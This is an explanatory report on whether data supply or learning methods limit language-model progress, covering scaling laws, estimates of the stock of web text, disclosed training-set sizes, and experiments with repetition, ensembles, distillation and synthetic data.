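# Whether Data or Methods Limit the Progress of AI Systems

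## Data, compute and methods, and what it means for one to be the limit

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text, which people use to answer questions, write software and carry out office tasks. Over the past decade, developers have improved these models largely by making them bigger and training them on more text with more computing power. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025), which is typical of this view, attributes much of the recent improvement to enlarging existing systems, and less to scientific breakthroughs than researchers had long expected. People disagree about what could end this growth. It could be the supply of training data, or it could be the way the models learn, which may be too wasteful, or wrong in some deeper respect, for more data to help much.

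### How developers make a language model

Developers first cut text into tokens, the units a model reads. Three English words make about four tokens on average. The model is a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters.

The first and longest stage is pre-training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes the loss, a measure of prediction error. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, so it is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for one half and 2.30 for one tenth. The program averages the loss over many tokens, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the average, and goes on to the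 next batch. After trillions of tokens, the model has picked up grammar, facts and some ability to reason, since all of these help with prediction.

The resulting model can continue a text but does not yet work well as an assistant. Developers therefore train it further, in a stage that the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI, calls post-training. They fine-tune the model on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts it according to a reward. The reward may reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. A simulated task with such a check is called an RL environment.

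Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the data, code and intermediate versions for every stage of one model family, so the relative size of each stage is public. They pre-trained the 32-billion-parameter model on 5.5 trillion tokens, continued with 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question answering, and then used another 100 billion to adapt the model to long documents. These three steps took about 47 days on up to 1,024 graphics processors. Fine-tuning, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning took about 9 more days. They put the cost at $2.75 million, whereas a leading system built from scratch costs hundreds of millions. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes the same sequence on a larger scale. The company pre-trained its bigger model on 33 trillion tokens, used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make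 separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, and then trained a single model to imitate them all.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when people use them. A shortage of text for pre-training therefore does not necessarily mean a shortage of other material a model can learn from.

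### The inputs

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training or running a model, counted in FLOP. A common approximation for pre-training is six operations per parameter per token. Llama 3.1, a model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 16 trillion tokens. The approximation gives 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the 3.8 × 10^25 recorded by Epoch AI, a research institute.

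Data is whatever the model learns from, including web pages, books, code, recorded demonstrations and, for reinforcement learning, environments. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, usefully separates three things that "more data" can mean. Data quantity is how much there is of a kind that developers already have, such as further encyclopedia articles. Data quality is how well the data demonstrates a skill. An expert's worked solution to a hard problem teaches the same mathematics better than a muddled forum answer does. Data coverage is which skills appear in the data at all. A collection of finished spreadsheets does not show how an analyst builds one, so adding more of them would not teach that skill.

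Methods are everything that determines how a system learns from given data and compute: the network's architecture, the training objective, the optimiser that adjusts the parameters, and the rest of the training recipe. Much of the argument depends on a method's sample efficiency, which is how much a learner improves per example. Today's models need far more data than a person to learn a new skill. Forethought distinguishes a trained network from the algorithm that trains it. A network trained on chess is poor at Go, but AlphaZero, the learning algorithm that mastered chess, also mastered Go when applied to it. Poor transfer by a trained network is therefore weak evidence about how widely a better learning method would apply.

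Data and methods overlap. For example, a new technique for filtering out bad web pages is a method, but it works by changing the data.

### What the scaling law predicts

The standard formula relating these quantities comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted a curve to the results:

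L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss at the end of pre-training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. For example, nobody can be sure which name follows "my sister is called". A/N^a is the added loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the added loss from training on a limited sample of text. The fitted exponents a and b set how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow.

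The published numbers need a correction. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a graph and found that the original curve fitted them badly. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding in the printed version made matters worse. Their own fit is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The 2022 work's advice to increase model size and data in equal proportion still held after the correction, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also supported it.

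Suppose now that a developer has 15 trillion tokens, about what Meta used for Llama 3 and DeepSeek for its V3 model, and can make the model as large as it likes. As N grows, the size penalty goes to zero. The data penalty stays where it is. Fifteen trillion to the power 0.3658 is about 66,000, and 2085.43 divided by 66,000 is 0.032, so the loss cannot fall below about 1.849. With 300 trillion tokens, twenty times as many, the data penalty is 0.011 and the loss stops at 1.828. (Whether that much usable text exists is another matter.) The original fit, taken without the rounding, gives different values:

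| Training tokens, with a model of unlimited size | Loss, corrected fit (2024) | Loss, original fit (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion | 1.849 | 1.766 |
| 300 trillion | 1.828 | 1.724 |
| Unlimited | 1.817 | 1.693 |

On the corrected fit, training on twenty times as much data lowers the loss by 0.021. That means the typical probability the model assigns to the correct next token rises from 15.7% to 16.1%, which looks negligible.

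Small differences in loss can go with noticeable differences in ability. The 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues compared two models trained with nearly the same compute: Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, and Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The corrected formula gives losses of about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a gap of only 0.026. Yet Chinchilla was clearly the better model, and the study reported an improvement of more than 7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The same reduction in loss may not bring the same gain in ability when losses are lower, and the formula has no term for ability.

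These figures are uncertain for other reasons too. The largest data set used in the fit had 500 billion tokens, and the example extrapolates to 30 and then 600 times that size. The two fits also differ by a factor of two in how much they estimate the extra data is worth. Finally, the assumption of an infinitely large model trained on a fixed data set is unrealistic and makes the result look too good. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) points out that the standard formula always predicts better results from a larger model, whereas real networks that are too large for their data begin to memorise it and do worse on new text.

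More importantly for this question, they observe that any such fit holds for one architecture, one kind of data and one training recipe, all of which affect the fitted constants. D counts tokens, so the formula accounts for changes in the quantity of data but not in its quality or coverage. It also treats methods as fixed, and a better method would change the constants. If a new method let a model learn as much from one token as it now learns from twenty, training on 15 trillion tokens would bring the loss to 1.828, the same loss as 300 trillion tokens with today's methods. In this formula, a gain in sample efficiency lowers the loss as much as an equal gain in data, and a curve fitted under one recipe cannot show which gain will be easier to get.

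### Three claims that people run together

"AI is limited by data" can mean at least three things.

- The shortage claim: data is the binding constraint now.
- The sufficiency claim: more data and compute, with the methods we have, would be enough for human-level ability.
- The missing-ingredient claim: human-level ability needs something that no amount of data or compute would supply.

A binding constraint is the input that would raise output most if it were increased while the others stayed fixed. It concerns only the next step and can differ between training runs. For Llama 3.1, which was trained on 16 trillion tokens, the corrected formula gives a size penalty of 0.044 and a data penalty of 0.031. Doubling the parameters would have lowered the loss by about 0.009 and doubling the tokens by about 0.007, so by this estimate data was not quite the binding constraint. In the example with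 the infinitely large model, data was the binding constraint by construction. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, make the same kind of diagnosis more formally, sorting training runs into compute-bound, data-bound and model-bound ones and allowing for developers who reuse or paraphrase their text.

The sufficiency claim is about the most a model can eventually do with more data, so it can be false even when the shortage claim is true. Suppose a job consists of 100 tasks. Sixty can be done in one sitting by anyone with the right knowledge. The other forty also require remembering what happened in earlier weeks, which the model cannot do. The model can now do 45 of the tasks. Doubling its training text would raise that to 50, and doubling its compute to 46. Giving it a memory would raise it only to 47, because most of the forty also require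 knowledge it has not yet learned. Data is the binding constraint, and a manager who can pay for only one improvement should buy text. But no amount of text will take the model past 60 tasks without a memory. Once it has learned the knowledge all the tasks require, adding a memory would let it do the other forty.

Conversely, if chips were scarce and good text plentiful, compute would be the binding constraint, but enough of both could still produce human-level ability. So evidence about whether developers are running short of text does not show whether text is all they need or something else is missing.

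The sufficiency and missing-ingredient claims cannot both be true, but both can fail in practice. Today's methods might reach human level, but only with a thousand times more data than people will ever write. In that case nothing would be missing in principle, but better methods would still be needed. Much of the disagreement arises because some people are talking about what is possible in principle and others about what a company could buy.

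### The main positions, and why history comes into it

Some people think progress is limited by data, and that developers most lack good human text or data on skills that people seldom write down. Others think methods are the limit, because models learn too inefficiently or lack abilities such as learning on the job, and they expect new ideas to decide the pace. A third group thinks scaling is enough, meaning that progress will continue with larger models, more compute and more data of the kinds already in use. Mixed views are common. Forethought, for example, holds that limits on data quantity and quality are already reducing the gains from larger pre-training runs, but that better learning methods, found by AI systems themselves, would eventually overcome the problem.

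It is hard to tell from the record of AI alone whether data or methods limit progress, because the record is short and the inputs grew together. Bigger models came with more data, more compute and better methods, often in the same year. Economic historians have spent much longer on a similar question, whether industrial growth depended on having coal or on knowing how to use it. They can compare regions and countries where the resource and the know-how arrived at different times, and they have tools for dividing growth between inputs and innovation and for estimating how easily one input replaces another. AI forecasters already draw on history too, though more casually. The OECD scenarios in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* pair each possible path to 2030 with a precedent. The precedent for slowing progress is antibiotics, where discoveries tailed off after the 1960s as existing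 search methods ran out of easy finds. The precedent for acceleration is DNA sequencing, which sped up between 2000 and 2020 because of new sequencing techniques.

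## How much training data exists and how fast it is being used

The best-known estimate of how much training text exists is Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024). It puts the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The central estimate matches the larger data set in the scaling-law example. The estimate covers text that people wrote and posted publicly. It excludes private messages, images, video and the output of AI models.

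### Counting the web

Nobody has a list of all web pages, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated the size of Google's index. They chose 100 words, from common to rare, measured how often each occurs in a large sample of clean web text, and looked up how many results Google reports for it. For example, if a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index holds about 250 billion pages. Estimates from the 100 words varied widely, with a median of 250 billion pages and a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1,200 billion.

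The estimate of text per page comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that most open training sets start from. An average page in it has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. Multiplying 250 billion pages by 7,000 bytes and dividing by 4 gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. The published median is higher, at 510 trillion, because it comes from a simulation in which every input varies over a range. Its 95% interval runs from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

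A second estimate, made as a check, starts from the people who write the text. Internet users uploaded an estimated 180 to 500 trillion tokens in 2024. Adding up all earlier years, each scaled to its number of users, gives 3,100 trillion. This total includes pages behind logins, so it serves as an upper bound.

Much of this text is poor training material. There is no agreed measure of quality, so the researchers looked at how much web text developers can throw away before the model gets worse. In one experiment, the best model came from a tenth of the original crawl, and adding the rest seemed to bring no benefit. They estimated that 10% to 40% of the text is usable.

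The last adjustment raises the estimate of available data, because a model can train on the same text several times and still learn from it, though less on each pass. Earlier experiments suggested that repetition could increase a data set's effective size by a factor of at most 3 to 15. Villalobos and colleagues capped the factor at 5, since developers rarely go beyond four passes.

The headline figure of about 300 trillion tokens counts the same text more than once. It is roughly a fifth of 510 trillion, or about 100 trillion tokens of distinct text, multiplied by three on the assumption that repetition makes each token worth three.

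### From a stock to a date

Villalobos and colleagues looked at about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024 and found that training sets had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.9 to 3.0. At that rate, training sets would grow from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens to 300 trillion in about three and a half years. The stock of data grows too, but they assume it grows by no more than 10% a year, which makes little difference to this estimate.

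Developers cannot keep that pace up without more chips, so the researchers made a second projection from compute. It assumes that developers want the best model for a given amount of training compute, which means about 20 tokens per parameter. With six operations per parameter per token, the data requirement is

D = √(20C/6)

where C is the training compute in FLOP. A run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP would need about 410 trillion tokens, close to what they expect the stock to be by then. Giving the two projections equal weight, they arrived at a median date of 2028 for using up the stock, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

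This still looks about right for compute. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used around 5 × 10^26 FLOP and that training compute is growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, the remaining hundredfold increase would take just under three years.

Developers would use up the stock of text sooner if they trained smaller models on more data, a practice called overtraining. Smaller models cost less to run, which matters a lot to a company with millions of users. Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter version had 214 training tokens per parameter, about eleven times the standard ratio. Compute depends on model size multiplied by data, so raising the ratio fivefold with the same compute takes √5, or about 2.2, times as much data. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that developers would then use up the stock in 2027, or in 2025 if they raised the ratio a hundredfold,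 which takes ten times as much data. In a simple model of a company's revenue and costs, they found that the hundredfold increase was the most profitable choice under some assumptions about customers.

That year has passed, and the training sets that developers have reported since are far smaller than 300 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* helps explain why. Its larger model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token, so its 33 trillion training tokens come to about 670 per active parameter. That is more than thirty times the standard ratio, though the comparison is loose because the ratio comes from models that use all their parameters for every token. Yet by the usual approximation the run took only about 10^25 FLOP, one five-thousandth of the run that would exhaust the stock. A developer can therefore heavily overtrain a model on modest compute without exhausting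 the stock.

### Why the 2022 forecast gave an earlier date

In an earlier paper, *Will we run out of ML data?*, the same group (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) expected developers to exhaust high-quality text before 2026, with median dates in 2024, and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. They estimated the high-quality stock at only about 10 trillion tokens, assuming that good data had to be a roughly even mix of web pages and curated material such as books and scientific papers.

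Two findings then raised the estimate. Carefully filtered web text trains better models than curated collections do, which increased the estimated stock of high-quality data about fivefold. Models also tolerate several passes through the same data, which increased the estimate by another factor of two to five.

Filtering and repetition, which are methods for getting more out of existing text, account for most of a thirtyfold increase in the estimated supply of data in under two years. The stock of usable tokens therefore depends on what developers know how to do with text, so any estimate of it can change as methods improve.

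In one sense the earlier forecast came true. Meta passed the 10-trillion mark with Llama 3 in April 2024, almost exactly on schedule, but progress continued. The forecasters had allowed for this, calling their assumptions of unchanged trends and no major gains in data efficiency unrealistic. After polling colleagues, they put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow scaling by 2040 at about 20%.

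### What developers have disclosed

The table compares some of the largest training sets on record with the 300 trillion tokens. The figures for Llama, Qwen3 and GLM 4.5 come from Epoch AI, and the others come from the technical reports *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), *DeepSeek-V4* and *Motif 3* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Date | Training tokens | Share of 300 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Meta | April 2024 | 15 trillion | 5% |
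| Llama 4 | Meta | April 2025 | 30 trillion | 10% |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | April 2025 | 36 trillion | 12% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 5% |
| GLM 4.5 | Zhipu AI | August 2025 | 23 trillion | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | 33 trillion | 11% |
| Motif 3 | Motif | August 2026 | 12.5 trillion | 4% |

The last column makes the supply look more ample than it is. DeepSeek's corpus has a little over 32 trillion tokens, so the company trained on it about once, and it is fairer to compare the corpus with the roughly 100 trillion tokens of distinct usable text. The corpus is about a third of that size, but some of it is licensed material from outside the public web, so the true share is lower.

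The counts are also not quite in the same unit, because Motif's tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, can treat several words as one token. The text that Motif counts as 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenisers the company compared.

The largest disclosed training set grew 2.4 times in the year from Llama 3 to Qwen3, exactly the historical rate, but disclosed growth then stopped. At that rate, the largest set would have reached about 86 trillion tokens by April 2026, but DeepSeek used 33 trillion. The reason is unclear. Good text may already be getting harder to find, developers may see better returns in post-training, or growth may have continued at companies that publish nothing. Epoch AI gives a faster growth rate of 3.7 times a year, but its list mixes disclosed figures with estimates. Its figure of 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's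 gpt-oss-120b is probably an estimate.

Some of the most important AI companies do not disclose how much data they train on. OpenAI published the size of GPT-3's training set in 2020, and Google published PaLM's in 2022, but OpenAI did not do so for GPT-4, nor did Google for Gemini Ultra. Villalobos and colleagues inferred a figure of about 13 trillion tokens for these two models from estimates of their compute. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which grades AI companies on what they make public, found that only Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer disclosed how much data they used; OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not. Eight companies scored zero on every question about the size, make-up or availability of their data.

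Even open developers mostly disclose how much training data they used but little about what it contains. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 models and model groups whose weights anyone can download. Developers stated the size of the data for 37 of them, but gave an adequate breakdown by subject for only three and by language for only two. They often disclose less in later releases. For example, DeepSeek's early models met 6 of the study's 24 criteria, while V4-Flash met 3. Outsiders can therefore track the quantity of data at a handful of companies, but hardly any can check what the data covers.

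### Access

Not all text on the web is available for training. *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data could run out of human-written text* (O'Brien, 2024), an Associated Press article, reports that some sites have tried to shut AI companies out, though often after the companies had already copied their pages. By 2024, OpenAI and Google were racing to secure good sources and sometimes paying for them, including Reddit posts and news articles. Wikipedia has placed few restrictions on the use of its volunteers' work. Publishers and authors have also sued developers for copying without permission, and a ruling in their favor could make a large amount of text unavailable or require developers to pay for it.

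Developers give few details about the data they pay for. DeepSeek states in the documentation for its V4 models that it pre-trains on public web data and data licensed from third parties. But the technical report names neither the data sets nor the licensors, as The Decoder pointed out in *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*.

The 300 trillion figure still counts text from closed or disputed sites. If half the usable text became off limits, training sets growing 2.4 times a year would reach the lower ceiling only nine or ten months sooner. The effect on quality could well be worse, because the owners with the most reason to charge for access or close their sites, such as news publishers, tend to have better text than the average web page.

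Selena Deckelmann of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told O'Brien that she hopes people will still have reasons to contribute as cheap machine-written text fills the web. If people gradually stop contributing, the stock of human text will hardly grow.

### Private text, video and robots

Much text is behind logins. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Facebook's three billion users had written about 100 trillion tokens in a decade. They also estimated that closed platforms as a whole hold about 760 trillion tokens, by dividing the text on each of several platforms by that platform's share of web traffic. They trust this figure only to within a factor of ten. Messaging apps hold more than a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens. Adding all of this to the web would delay the exhaustion of training text by only about a year and a half. Using it would also be a serious breach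 of privacy, and nobody could put it all into one training run because competing companies each hold a part.

The published estimate is 300 trillion tokens for images and 1,350 trillion for video, assuming that one image or one second of video is worth about 30 tokens of text. The video figure looks too low given the estimate's own inputs. People upload 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, which over ten years comes to nearly 300 trillion tokens, not the published 100 trillion. Since YouTube has about 7% of internet traffic, the total for all video would be about 4,000 trillion. This correction changes the conclusion less than its size suggests, because a stock nine times larger lasts only two and a half years longer at the old growth rate, and 30 tokens per second is generous given that speech carries no more than four or five. It is also mostly unknown how much video helps a model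 with writing or reasoning.

Robot demonstrations are much scarcer than text or video. People write and film for their own reasons, but a demonstration usually exists only because somebody operated a robot to make it. At the same conversion rate of 30 tokens per second, a laboratory that ran ten robots for eight hours a day would collect about 3 billion tokens' worth in a year, one ten-thousandth of DeepSeek's text corpus. Matching that corpus would take one robot about 35,000 years of continuous recording, or ten thousand robots three and a half years. This compares volume and not usefulness, since a second of robot movement may be far more useful for training a robot than 30 tokens of text. The shortage claim is therefore much easier to defend for robots than for language models.

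### What an inventory can and cannot date

Exponential growth makes the forecast look more reliable than it is. If training sets keep growing 2.4 times a year, a tenfold error in the estimated stock of text, the full width of the 90% interval, moves the date by only 2.6 years. The date therefore depends mostly on the growth rate, which developers choose. They will presumably slow down once the next trillion tokens cost more than they are worth, and the disclosed figures suggest that some may already have done so. The forecast estimates only when cheap public text will run out if an old growth trend continues.

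The projection does not include prices, although Villalobos and colleagues did estimate the cost of paying people to write more. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. That is poor value for general pre-training, but paying for a small amount of expert work might be worthwhile when the web has few examples of a skill.

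Developers could also keep enlarging the model while holding the data at 300 trillion tokens. By the corrected scaling law, this would bring gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in compute with unlimited data, but it would require 100 to 1,000 times more compute. The researchers thought this approach could sustain progress, at a slowing rate, for another three to six years before a plateau. Developers can also use synthetic data, which at the time of the estimate worked best in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers.

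Better methods can also make up for missing data by getting more out of each token. Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who had no part in the study, told O'Brien he doubted that developers need ever larger models, because they can also build more skilled systems by training for particular tasks.

Epoch AI's researchers thought that progress after 2030 would require new techniques, and they expected the search for these to succeed, partly because there was so much room to spend more on it. When Villalobos and colleagues wrote in 2024, the leading laboratories spent far more on compute than on obtaining data, and the researchers expected a real shortage to reverse that.

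## Training experiments in which data is kept scarce

Researchers can study a data shortage before a real one arrives. They give a model a small, fixed amount of text, change the methods or the compute, and see how far the loss falls. Then they work out how much extra text would have brought the same improvement. This lets them express the benefit of a method as an amount of data, at least for models small enough to train many times.

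### Repeating the same text

The simplest response to a shortage is to train on the same text again. Most developers of large language models used to make only a single pass, or epoch, through their data. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models to measure how much repetition hurts performance. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes through 44 billion tokens, while another of the same size made one pass through 178 billion. The model trained on a quarter of the text ended with a loss only 0.5% higher.

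They summed up their results in a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would be worth as much as the repeated text:

D' = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" estimates the amount of fresh text that would be as useful as repeated data. Its formula for this effective data is U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)), where U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant fitted at about 15. Four epochs (R = 3) give effective data of 3.7 times U, close to the 4 times U that fresh text would give. Sixteen epochs give 10.5 times U instead of 16, and the benefit of further repeats fades quickly. The effective data never exceeds about 16 times U, however long training lasts. Adding Python code to the training data could help as much as doubling the English text, even on tests that involved no code.

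The formula overestimates the value of heavy repetition. With enough passes over the same text, a model overfits, meaning it memorises the text and its loss on new text rises. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in models trained for 44 epochs, but their formula allows loss only to level off, not to rise. They expected that suitable regularisation, meaning any technique that discourages memorising, could prevent overfitting.

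### Two hundred million tokens and unlimited compute

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied a much more severe shortage. They used only 200 million tokens of web text, about 150 million words, and set no limit on compute. The standard approach when data is scarce is to repeat the data and enlarge the model, but both steps eventually made the results worse. A 300-million-parameter model got worse after too many passes over the data. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even though the researchers had tuned the number of passes for each. The lowest loss they could reach this way was 3.75.

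What restored progress was weight decay, an old and simple form of regularisation. At every training step, the optimiser shrinks each parameter slightly towards zero, so a parameter stays large only if the data keeps pushing it up. Developers usually set the strength of weight decay to 0.1. Kim and colleagues found that 0.8 was best for their smallest model and 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, for their two largest. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, that means shrinking the parameters by up to 0.32% per step instead of 0.01%. Once they had tuned weight decay, learning rate and the number of epochs together at each size, larger models were better again, and the losses followed the curve

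L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

with N in billions of parameters. On this fit, a single model trained on these 200 million tokens cannot get below 3.43, however large it is.

They then trained several models in place of one larger one. The models differed only in their random starting values and the order of the text, and the researchers averaged their predictions for each token. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models beat the 3.43 limit. This may be because text offers several clues to the next word, and a single network tends to rely on some and neglect the rest, while networks with different starting values pick up different clues. As more models are added, the ensemble's loss approaches 3.34. Training each model for more passes and with less weight decay than is best for a single model made it more overfitted on its own, but lowered the ensemble's limit to 3.27. Letting both the number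 and the size of the models grow lowered the limit to 3.17.

| What grows without limit | Lowest loss | Data saving over the standard recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (best standard model) | 3.75 | 1 |
| Size of one model, with tuned weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 |
| Number of 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 | about 3.0 |
| The same, with settings tuned for the ensemble | 3.27 | about 3.7 |
| Number and size of the models | 3.17 | 5.17 |

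Only the loss of 3.75 was measured on a trained model. The other losses are the limits of fitted curves, though repeat runs moved the single-model limits by no more than 0.02. The largest ensemble that the researchers trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters, needed 3.75 times less data than the standard recipe (the match with the loss is a coincidence).

To convert losses into amounts of data, Kim and colleagues repeated the work with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. For each recipe they fitted a curve of the form L = A/D^a + E, where D is the number of distinct tokens. The exponents a were nearly the same, between 0.23 and 0.24, and so were the floors E, between 1.89 and 1.96. If they are exactly the same, two recipes differ only in A, and the better recipe needs less data by the factor

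(A2/A1)^(1/a)

where A2 belongs to the poorer recipe and A1 to the better one. The factor is then the same for every amount of data. For a worked example, take middle values of 1.925 for the floor and 0.235 for the exponent. The standard recipe ends 1.825 above the floor and the best ensemble 1.245 above it, so A2/A1 is 1.466. Raising that to the power 1/0.235 gives 5.1, close to the published 5.17. (The table's two approximate savings come from the same calculation.)

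The saving is this large in large part because the exponent is small. With an exponent of 0.37, about that of the corrected scaling law, the same ratio would give only a 2.8-fold saving. The claim that the saving is constant is based on only four amounts of data, and Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than 9,000 times the largest of them. Kim and colleagues call these fits noisy.

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one of its members, which would matter a great deal in a commercial product. The researchers avoided this with distillation, in which one model learns from the output of another. They generated text with an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, then trained a new model of that size on a mixture of this text and the original 200 million tokens. The best ordinary model of that size had a loss of 3.57, and the ensemble had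 a loss of 3.32. The new model reached 3.36, keeping 83% of the ensemble's improvement with an eighth of the compute needed to run it.

The best ensemble also beat the best model without tuned weight decay on three multiple-choice tests of everyday physics and basic science, by 9% on average. The researchers ran these tests only after choosing their recipes by loss, so they cannot have tuned the recipes to the tests.

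In another experiment, Kim and colleagues gave an existing 3-billion-parameter model further training on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight copies, trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens got 39.2%. They count this as a 17.5-fold saving in data, which seems generous because the full-data run used settings from an earlier study. On the 4 billion tokens, a smaller batch size alone raised the score from 30.6% to 34.5%, so a well-tuned run on all 73 billion might have beaten the ensemble.

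### Scaling laws for limited data

The 2023 formula gives a repeated token the same value in every model. Work in 2026 suggests that large models benefit less from repetition than small ones. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) therefore adds a penalty for overfitting to the standard scaling law. The model still learns from repeated tokens, but the penalty grows with every pass, and faster for larger models and smaller data sets.

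The law that Bryant and Liu published in May 2026 also has a term for overfitting:

L = E + (L0 − E) × h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/D^δ

Here D counts distinct examples, T counts the examples the model sees, including repeats, and L0 is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. The three parts of h stand for a model that is too small, one trained too briefly, and one too large for its data. The researchers tested the law by holding back the runs with the most compute or the most data and predicting them from the others. The law beat five earlier formulas in 16 of 18 such tests. The data came from the researchers' own small experiments on handwritten digits, photographs, a physics simulation and simple stories, plus five published collections of language-model runs.

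Because the law separates distinct data from total training, it can be used to work out how a developer should respond to prices. In a worked example by Bryant and Liu, data becomes a thousand times more expensive relative to compute, which is roughly the price difference between web text and expert work. The best plan then uses about 140 times less distinct data and makes 1,250 passes through it instead of three. Bryant and Liu chose the overfitting constants for illustration, so the direction of these changes is informative but their exact size isn't very meaningful.

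The July 2026 law by Qin and colleagues sorts training runs by what limits them. It depends on how much a derived token (one that is repeated or paraphrased) is worth as a fraction of a fresh one. A run is compute-bound as long as more derived tokens would lower the loss. It is data-bound when they would not but fresh text would, and model-bound when only a larger model would.

Qin and colleagues tested this on models of 14 to 600 million parameters with 30 million to 30 billion distinct tokens, using more than 250,000 hours on H100 chips. To check the law, they fitted it to their two smallest model sizes and predicted the results for the rest, which were up to 20 times larger. The typical error was about 8%, which is respectable for that much extrapolation but larger than many of the effects in this field.

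Their results replace the constant R* of 15 with a number that falls as model size and tokens per parameter increase. By their fitted formula, a 600-million-parameter model with 20 tokens per parameter can gain at most about four times its corpus from repetition. A model with 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens could gain only a tenth of its corpus.

This matters for the estimate of 300 trillion usable tokens, which counts about 100 trillion distinct tokens three times. If repetition added only a tenth, the stock would be equivalent to about 110 trillion tokens, and developers would exhaust it a little over a year sooner. But 5 trillion parameters is more than 8,000 times the size of the largest model in the study, so the extrapolation is only weak evidence that repetition may not triple the usable stock for models that large.

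### Training on text that models write

Developers can also enlarge a data set with synthetic data, which an AI model generates. The best-known objection is that synthetic data can cause model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues reported that models deteriorate when each generation is trained on the output of the one before.

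Suppose a word makes up one in a million tokens, and each model learns from a million tokens written by the previous one. There is about a 37% chance that the word never appears in them, in which case neither the next model nor any later one can learn it. Rare words, facts and phrases disappear in this way, and the text becomes steadily more uniform.

Collapse does not follow if developers keep the original text in the training set, because models can still learn rare words from it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues made this objection in *Is model collapse inevitable?* (2024), where they added synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing it. Kim and colleagues point out that the comparisons in that work did not hold compute or the amount of data equal. The work is therefore better evidence that developers can avoid collapse than that synthetic data is useful.

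Kim and colleagues provide stronger evidence that model-written text is useful. They had a 300-million-parameter model write text, mixed it with the 200 million real tokens, and trained a new model of the same size on the mixture. The new model clearly beat the first and reached a loss of about 3.43, the limit for a single model of any size trained on the real text alone.

This is possible even though the first model's output cannot contain any information about the web that was not in its own training data. A model does not learn everything it could from its training text, so a second version of the same material can still help. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) compares this to cropping and flipping photographs when training a vision model, which adds no new information but makes memorising harder.

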